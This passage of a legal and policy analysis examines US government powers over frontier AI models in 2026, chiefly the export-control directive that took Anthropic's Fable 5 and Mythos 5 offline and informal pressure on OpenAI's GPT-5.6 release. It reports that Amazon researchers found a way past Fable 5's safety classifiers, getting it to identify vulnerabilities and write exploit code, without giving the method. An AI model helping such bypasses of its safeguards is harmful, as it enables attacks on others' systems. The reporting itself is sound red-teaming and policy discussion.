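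EO 14110's original threshold of 10^26 operations is now too high to cover some frontier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less compute than that. Some of them advanced the frontier. If the order were still in force with its original threshold, Anthropic would not have had to report those models as large training runs, however good they were at hacking.

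The cause is better training methods. If researchers learn to get the same capability from a tenth of the computation, a model that would have needed 2 × 10^26 operations needs only 2 × 10^25, and falls below the threshold without becoming any safer. Commerce could lower the threshold, as Biden's order allowed, but would have to do so repeatedly. Each cut would also cover more companies whose models are large but not especially capable.

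Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders therefore can't reliably check which developers are over a threshold. Officials would need records from the developer, and they would need a statute like section 705 to demand them.

The cluster threshold has held up better, because a company needs a great deal of computing power to run experiments and serve customers even when each final training run is modest. Under EO 14110, anyone with a large cluster had to report it, whatever they trained on it, which would tell officials which companies to look at. EO 14409 instead uses a test of cyber capability, which is closer to what officials care about, but nobody knows whether a model meets it until someone has built and tested the model. A sensible reporting law might use computing power to decide which companies must test their models,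 and the test results to decide what happens next.

### Emergency economic powers

Biden used a different statute for cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 applies once a president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The president can then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and require records of those transactions. Presidents mostly use the act for sanctions.

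Section 4.2(c) of EO 14110 required the Commerce Secretary to propose rules that would make American cloud companies report when a foreign person rented their computers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Another clause would have required foreign resellers to check their customers' identities. For example, if a company in Singapore resold an American firm's computing power to a laboratory elsewhere, the American firm would have had to get the laboratory's name from the reseller and give it to Commerce.

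Biden relied on an emergency over malicious hacking that Barack Obama declared in 2015 and later presidents renewed. He also built on an order about checking foreign cloud customers, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. Revoking EO 14110 did not cancel that order. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when Trump returned to office.

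IEEPA's penalties are much heavier than those in the DPA. A civil penalty can reach $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful breach can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

The Supreme Court limited the Act in February 2026, in Learning Resources v. Trump, a challenge to Trump's tariffs. It held, six to three, that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the main opinion, and two other justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine. The remaining three in the majority thought reading the statute in the ordinary way was enough.

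The ruling left the power to block foreign transactions intact, so a rule about foreign customers of cloud companies would still be close to the Act's core powers. A rule requiring every American developer to submit its models for testing would be much further from them. The government would have to claim that the threat came from abroad and that a foreign interest was involved, perhaps because foreigners subscribe to the model. It would also have to argue that the power to "regulate" includes requiring tests before release. After Learning Resources, judges are likely to ask why Congress would have hidden such a large power in that word.

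A developer could raise those points in a suit against Commerce or the Treasury, and could also cite an exemption in IEEPA. The act does not let a president restrict the import or export of "informational materials", apart from some items under export control. In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers, or even its weights, are informational materials too. The argument is stronger for the answers, which people read, than for the weights, which only a computer can use.

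Export-control law is a separate power with its own statute, and it was the one Commerce used against Anthropic in June 2026.

### Conditions in federal contracts

The government can also make demands of companies it buys from. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act, lets the president set policies for an "economical and efficient" system of federal purchasing. Presidents have used it to impose conditions on federal contractors, including some conditions only loosely related to what the contractors sell.

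Trump has already done this with AI in EO 14319, from July 2025. It told agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of accuracy and ideological neutrality, and to put those standards in their contracts. If an agency ends a contract because the developer violated the standards, the developer may have to pay for removing the model. The order affects only developers that sell to the government.

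Courts have disagreed about how far the Procurement Act goes. In AFL-CIO v. Kahn (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington let Jimmy Carter require contractors to follow limits on wages and prices, because it found a "sufficiently close nexus" between the limits and cheaper purchasing. In 2003 the same court upheld George W. Bush's order on union notices. But in 1996 it struck down Bill Clinton's order against contracting with companies that permanently replaced strikers, because federal labour law let companies do that. The 1996 decision matches Jackson's reasoning, since a president's general power over purchasing gave way to a specific choice by Congress.

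Courts split more sharply over Biden's orders. Three federal appeals courts ruled against his requirement that contractors' employees get vaccinated against Covid-19, or refused to let the government enforce it against the parties that sued. They saw it as a public-health measure with little connection to purchasing. A fourth upheld it but vacated its decision after Biden dropped the requirement. Two appeals courts found the Procurement Act broad enough to support his $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers, while a panel of a third found it was not.

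These cases suggest that a condition on an AI developer is safest when it concerns the model the government is buying. If the Treasury wants a chatbot for its staff, it can easily explain why CAISI should test that chatbot first. It would be harder to defend a condition that the developer also submit every other model it releases, including those it sells only to the public. Kahn supports such a condition, since Carter's limits applied to a contractor's wages and prices generally, but the vaccine cases weigh against it.

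A developer that dislikes a condition can decline to bid, which is the main difference from a duty under the DPA. It can protest the terms of a tender before bidding, or sue the agency and argue that the president has exceeded his authority under the Procurement Act. If the condition restricts what the company says outside its government work, the company can add a First Amendment claim, because the Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government may not use funding to control a recipient's speech outside the programme it pays for.

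Once a developer has signed a contract, it has fewer options. The agency can end the contract for a breach, and if the developer knowingly lied about its testing to get paid, the government can recover three times its losses under the False Claims Act. An agency may also be able to exclude a supplier on security grounds, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, but it needs a different statute to do so.

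## Export controls as enforcement: the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 case

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed EO 14409, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had never before forced a company to withdraw a frontier model.

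### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software flaws. Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so Fable 5's safeguards had to keep the public from misusing the same abilities.

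Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified officials of the release several times and they did not object. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that another source close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment. No law required that approval, and it did not protect Anthropic later.

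Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A newer dispute concerned who could use the first version of Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

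**Thursday 11 June.** Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on a call scheduled on another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

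**Friday 12 June.** Accounts of the next few hours conflict. Officials say they tried persuasion first. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on Politico, describes about a day of discussions in which Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross tried to get Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the administration, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no details.

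Both sides agree that officials demanded a withdrawal before they issued a legal order. The 90-minute deadline came with the phone call, about four hours before the letter, though some later summaries wrongly say it was the time Anthropic had to comply with the directive.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In it, Lutnick told Amodei to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but not American customers.

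Amodei called Lutnick that night and said he now realised the models would have to go offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*. Both models were unavailable by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models stayed online.

### The talks and the conditions

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. That day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts published a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The Anthropic staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security specialists think no developer can currently build.

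The talks became more productive once they turned to technical detail. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, went through the models' behaviour with government specialists. The US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA told the company its first changes were not good enough. Anthropic then made further fixes.

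On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which removed Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He could change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the controls for a few more days, even though it was the version with more safeguards. Anybody could sign up for Fable 5, whereas officials knew who would be using Mythos 5.

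Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) and to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, who relies on Reuters:

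- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

Neither account mentions a numerical standard. The "over 99%" in many reports is Anthropic's own figure for how often its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report. (CyberScoop gives 99.9%, which is more than the company claimed.) The result probably helped to persuade officials, but it covers only one technique, and there is no evidence that Commerce set 99% as a pass mark for Anthropic or anyone else. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

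Anthropic published its own, more detailed promises the same day. It said it would give government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, let them test the safeguards, assign staff and computing power to joint research, and take part in the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Nobody has published the full terms it agreed with Commerce.

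Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. The firm represented a company that sued over the directive, so it is not neutral, but its description fits the quotations from Lutnick's earlier letter. No court would enforce Anthropic's promises to the government, but Commerce could respond to a breach by trying to shut the models down again.

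### How one letter can impose a licence requirement

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute on exports of dual-use goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The Act lets the Commerce Secretary list controlled items, list foreign people and uses that threaten national security, and restrict exports accordingly, according to the U.S. District Court for D.C. in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises these powers through the Export Administration Regulations.

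Most exporters look up their product's category on a public list to find out whether it needs a licence for the destination country. BIS can also write to one company and tell it that a particular export now needs a licence. This letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately and usually stays confidential. BIS has sent such letters to chip companies about sales to China, including one to Nvidia in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). They often precede a public rule, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains.

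Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule exists because a foreign engineer who learns a controlled manufacturing process in California can take that knowledge home without a customs check. Lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign. A Canadian researcher with a work visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office would have needed a licence under the directive, but a Canadian colleague with a green card would not.

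Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code**, part of the 2018 Act, covers emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, and gives telling a person that they need a licence as an example.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the regulations** lets BIS demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

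The penalties are much larger than those in the Defense Production Act. A wilful violation of the Export Control Reform Act is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and Commerce can take away a company's right to export. If each foreign customer's use counted as a separate violation, the total fines for a service with hundreds of millions of users could be enormous. Because of these penalties, Anthropic could not safely leave Fable 5 running while it argued about the law.

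It would also have had trouble getting a judge to review the directive. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its sections on judicial review (section 4821, GovInfo). A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their statutory power. The second kind of claim, called ultra vires, rarely works. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared it to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate last-minute long throw in American football.

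FedEx sued Commerce in 2019, arguing that it could not inspect millions of parcels a day and that the department was unlawfully holding it responsible for customers' illegal exports. The district court dismissed the case, and the appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal in 2022. Anthropic had a similar problem because it could not check the nationality of every user. FedEx's defeat suggests that Anthropic would not have won a case on impracticality alone.

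### Was the directive lawful?

The government can reasonably argue that Congress gave it this kind of power. Section 4817 concerns emerging technology, and a model that can break into computer systems seems a natural example. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the legal framework "facially plausible", a more favorable assessment than he gives the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. Mayer Brown adds that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to a concern about foreign military intelligence.

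The main difficulty is working out what Anthropic exported. Rozenshtein separates three possible answers.

| Possible export | Whom a control would cover | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Foreign staff who handle the weights, and anybody abroad who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive them |
| The model's answers | Foreign users who receive controlled information, such as instructions for a cyberattack tool | Lutnick controlled the whole model and named no such information |
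| Remote access to the model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

Control over the weights has the best legal basis, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic keeps the weights on servers and sends customers only text. To stop foreign customers from using Fable 5, Commerce needed the third theory, which is weak. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

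Commerce could answer that access to a model gives away more than access to a spreadsheet program. A foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether this possibility makes access an export. A skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States does not count as a deemed export. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't count for ordinary software, it's hard to see why it should for Fable 5. The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on an exception for widely published software, but that argument looks weaker because the company had published access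 to the model, not the model itself.

Section 744.22 poses two more problems for Lutnick's directive. It names particular countries, but the directive applied to every foreign person, including citizens of close allies. Lutnick could argue that a Chinese agent might sign up through an account in Canada, and that Anthropic could not have told the agent from a Canadian customer. That is a real concern with an online service, but the regulation also refers to the risk from "specific exports", and it would be hard to describe every use by every foreigner as specific.

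The other problem is procedural. Under section 4817, officials are supposed to identify an emerging technology first, through an interagency process with public comment. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce whether it had done so (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered in July, when he told a House committee that the directive had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He said that "is informed" letters follow a different process from licence applications, according to S&P Global (2026). That may be true of such letters in general, but it does not explain how AI models came to be identified as an emerging technology under section 4817.

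### Bernstein and the licensing of code

Some critics also raised the First Amendment, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The best-known case is Bernstein v. Department of Justice. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program in the early 1990s, and the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish its source code. He sued in 1995, and control over most encryption moved to the Commerce Department during the case.

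In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, so requiring a licence to publish it was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. The Constitution allows very few such rules. The majority objected in particular to the licensing procedure, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, could delay a decision indefinitely, and faced no meaningful review in court.

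All three objections apply to the directive of 12 June. Lutnick gave no standard for granting a licence and no deadline for a decision, and the 2018 Act still exempts most decisions from judicial review. If using a model is speech, or if Americans have a right to receive its answers, the directive looks a lot like the rule that Bernstein defeated.

But the decision is of limited use to critics. The court withdrew it to rehear the case before a larger panel, the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and no final appeal ruling followed. Even the withdrawn opinion covered only source code, which people can read. People don't read model weights to learn what their author thinks, and Anthropic was selling a service rather than publishing a text. The government would say that it was controlling what Fable 5 could do to a computer network, not the ideas it expressed. A court would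 probably take the speech claim seriously for the model's answers, but might still accept the restriction as a security measure.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that the company dropped the case after access returned. No court ruled on the directive, so its legality is unsettled. On the public evidence, Commerce could probably require a licence for foreign staff to handle the weights if it followed the procedure in section 4817, but probably not for every foreign customer who asks Fable 5 a question. It is much less certain that a judge would have said so, given how hard Congress has made it to sue.

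### Was it wise?

The case for acting quickly starts from the fact that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. If someone found a reliable way around all the safeguards, anyone could use an exceptionally good hacking tool, and Anthropic could not undo the attacks. The warning came from Amazon, which knew the model well and had little reason to exaggerate because it had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic. Officials say they asked Anthropic to act before they imposed the controls, and that it did not take them seriously. One official described the controls as "a last resort" and said the administration had spent hours pleading with the company to cooperate, according to NDTV.

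Anthropic disputes how serious the warning was. According to the company, Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask.

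These tests are good evidence that Amazon's report did not describe a disaster. If an attacker could get the same help from a model that was already public, taking Fable 5 offline achieved little. But the tests don't show how much further the technique could have gone, and officials had less than a day to find out. Anthropic also ran the tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. Anthropic says CAISI later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. However, CAISI and the NSA had rejected the company's first fix. Kessler told Congress that the directive was based on the government's own evaluation, not on a phone call. The government has not published that evaluation, so outsiders can't check whether it found anything worse than Amazon did.

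A pause of a few days might have been defensible on those facts. An 18-day pause is harder to justify, as is using a rule about foreigners to recall a product from Americans. According to Lutnick's reported reply to Amodei, the recall was the purpose, but the export-control statute does not let him stop an American company from serving American customers. The directive led to a full recall only because Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones. A developer that verified its users' nationality could have complied while keeping Fable 5 available to Americans, including criminals.

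The directive also gave other developers no standard to follow. An administration official told Axios that other models were below Mythos's level, and that any model at or above it would have to go through the administration. That is a rough principle, but nobody outside the government can tell where the level is. It also fits the warning poorly, because weaker models could do what Amazon had reported. The Cato Institute argued that if such restrictions were lawful and necessary, the government should have applied them to many other companies' models.

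Some people suspected the directive was revenge. Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to it by celebrating the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection. The NSA's earlier push for controls suggests at least some officials had a security motive. They may also have been quicker to believe the worst about a company they disliked.

The shutdown also hurt security, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 helped defenders find flaws. The organisations in Project Glasswing lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, even inferior ones, and encourage other countries to build replacements.

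Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a trusted evaluation process and of remedies between inaction and a shutdown. One such remedy might be an order to block a particular kind of request while CAISI checks a report, with a fixed date for a decision. Mayer Brown suggest that BIS could instead publish a control in a temporary category for items not yet on its main list. All developers would then know which technical features required a licence. That would be fairer than a private letter, though it would not settle whether remote access is an export.

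In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statute with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress would have to create such a system if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off.

### How the directive relates to EO 14409

Lutnick relied on the 2018 Act and its regulations when Commerce acted against Anthropic, and he could have used them in the same way if Trump had never signed EO 14409. The order contained nothing for Commerce to enforce, and on 12 June officials had not yet finished the voluntary framework or the test for covered frontier models.

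The order did not prevent him from acting either, because section 3(c)'s disclaimer of mandatory licensing does not affect powers under other laws. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the directive "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed". That is legally wrong, and the directive was closer to a recall because it came after the release. But the phrase fairly describes what followed, since Anthropic then needed official permission to bring Fable 5 back. Lutnick wrote in a post on 30 June that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

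The episode also changed the risks of declining the voluntary framework. Anthropic had given officials early access and still lost its models for 18 days, so cooperation does not guarantee protection, but staying out may be riskier. When Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler in July whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. Declining to join does not violate export law, and BIS would still need grounds under the 2018 Act to send another letter. But BIS sent the last letter within a day of a phone call, and developers will consider that when deciding whether to share their next models.

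## Requests without an order: GPT-5.6 and the law on official pressure

On Wednesday 24 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would at first release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. The federal government had asked for this limited release, and OpenAI agreed. No written order to the company has been reported.

### From request to release

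The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Both offices advise the president but do not regulate companies. Axios calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

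Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had sent Anthropic the export-control directive 12 days earlier, also spoke to Altman that Wednesday. Accounts of the conversation differ in tone. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, says he warned OpenAI not to proceed without approval from more agencies. Neither account mentions a threatened penalty. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* notes that much of the detail comes from Altman's remarks to staff and from unnamed sources, and that OpenAI had not published the terms.

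The preview began on Friday 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected limits this severe, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

It is unclear how much say officials had over which customers got access. Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. OpenAI's public statement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), mentions only partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports instead that OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback. If OpenAI would have dropped any customer that officials objected to, their feedback had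 much the same effect as approval.

CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The company said it had received a green light from government leaders (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were.

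The White House rejected that description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". According to Axios, the White House also said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

### What changes when nothing is in writing

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave no standard for getting a licence and no end date, so a written order does not always include these. But the letter cited a statute and a regulation and named the two models it covered, which gave other people something to challenge. Within 11 days, members of Congress had questioned it and a customer had sued.

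OpenAI had nothing comparable to appeal. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can usually challenge only a "final agency action", a decision that completes an agency's process and has legal consequences. A phone call asking for more tests probably doesn't qualify. OpenAI would first have had to prove what Lutnick said, and the government could have replied that the company was free to ignore him.

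An informal request does have one advantage, which is that the company can negotiate. OpenAI could arrange a limited preview and keep serving some customers, while Anthropic had to turn off both of its models for everyone. If officials have a real concern and expect to resolve it in two weeks, many companies would prefer an informal request to a directive. But nobody had promised OpenAI two weeks, and Altman could only tell staff that he hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks later".

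### How courts separate persuasion from coercion

Officials may try to persuade companies, and often do, but the First Amendment does not let them use threats to suppress speech that they could not ban directly. The Supreme Court set out this rule in Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from "objectionable" books. The commission had no power to ban or prosecute anything, so it wrote to a book distributor, listed titles it disliked, thanked him in advance for his cooperation, and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. It also sent its lists to the local police, and an officer visited the distributor to ask what action he had taken. He stopped selling the books. Four publishers sued and won because the Court found that the commission's actions, despite their polite wording, amounted to a system of informal censorship.

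NRA v. Vullo (2024) concerned a regulator with far more power. The National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, had told executives at Lloyd's that she would go easier on unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that the NRA could pursue its claim. The case was at an early stage, so the justices assumed that the NRA's account was true. They drew on four factors that lower courts use to tell a threat from an attempt to persuade:

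- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient;
- whether the recipient took the message as a threat;
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing.

No factor decides a case alone, and a threat can be implied.

In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), two states and five social-media users accused federal officials of pressuring platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled against them six to three because they lacked standing, meaning they had not shown an injury that the officials caused and a court could remedy. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had started before much of the pressure, so it was hard to attribute any particular removal to officials. The users also wanted an order against future pressure, but had not shown that officials were likely to harm them again.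 The Court therefore did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms.

### Applying the factors to GPT-5.6

| Factor | Evidence of coercion | Evidence of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Words and tone | Lutnick reportedly warned OpenAI not to proceed without more sign-offs | Other accounts describe a request, and Altman called the talks collaborative |
| Power over the company | Lutnick's department had just forced a rival's models offline | The two White House offices behind the request cannot penalise a company |
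| How the company took it | OpenAI accepted limits it had not expected and said it disliked | OpenAI called the preview the strongest path to a broad release |
| Mention of consequences | None reported, but OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic | None reported, and officials had said they did not plan to extend the controls |

Digital Today relays a 13 June report that the White House had no plan to extend the export controls to other AI companies, but this may not have reassured OpenAI much after Lutnick called.

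The second factor is the most damaging for the government, because a warning is more threatening from an official who has just used a power against your competitor than from an adviser. The other three factors depend mostly on what Lutnick said and how OpenAI's executives understood it, so a judge would want emails and testimony. OpenAI could plausibly have claimed coercion on the public evidence, but would probably have needed more to win at trial.

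Even clear proof of a threat might not have been enough, because all three cases are about speech. They do not stop officials from pressuring a company about the brakes in its cars, for example. OpenAI would have had to show that releasing a model is protected speech, and no court has settled that question. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression, and a developer could argue that it makes similar choices when it trains a model to answer in a certain way. But in 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

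The government would add that it was worried about what GPT-5.6 could do to computer networks, not about any opinions in its answers. Vullo allegedly wanted to punish the NRA for its views, but nobody has suggested that officials objected to the political content of GPT-5.6's answers. Judges are usually more lenient when the government's aim has nothing to do with ideas. OpenAI could reply that the limits covered everything the models did, including writing essays, when officials could have asked it to hold back only the hacking abilities. That's a decent argument, but it matters only if a court first accepts that a model's answers are speech.

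### Who could sue, and for what

OpenAI would have had little trouble showing standing during the preview, since it was losing sales. Murthy would have made standing harder to show for a customer left off the list. OpenAI's statement helps such a customer, because the company wrote that it was limiting the preview "at their request". But OpenAI also cited its own uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release, so the government could argue that OpenAI would have made some customers wait anyway.

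A court also could no longer order GPT-5.6's release once the model was public. A plaintiff would have had to show that officials were likely to do the same thing again, perhaps by pointing to OpenAI's talk of a "repeatable process" for future models. Nor could a plaintiff realistically seek damages instead. The NRA could seek them from Vullo because an 1871 statute allows lawsuits against state officials, but no equivalent statute covers federal officials. In Egbert v. Boule (2022), the Supreme Court refused to allow damages claims against federal officials for retaliation over speech.

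A developer may also decide that it has too much to lose by refusing, because the government buys AI services, rules on export licences and tests the next model as well as this one. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman confirmed continuing talks over a possible government stake in OpenAI, but said earlier reports of the proposal contained many inaccuracies. The Next Web adds that the arrangement gave OpenAI some political cover, because it is harder to blame a company alone for a model the government helped to review.

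### What refusal cost Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows what can happen to a company that refuses a government demand. The comparison with OpenAI is imperfect because the dispute was about contract terms, which a customer is entitled to insist on, rather than a release. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had a defence agreement worth up to $200 million, under a usage policy that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to allow "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies. He also said he might use the Defense Production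 Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions.

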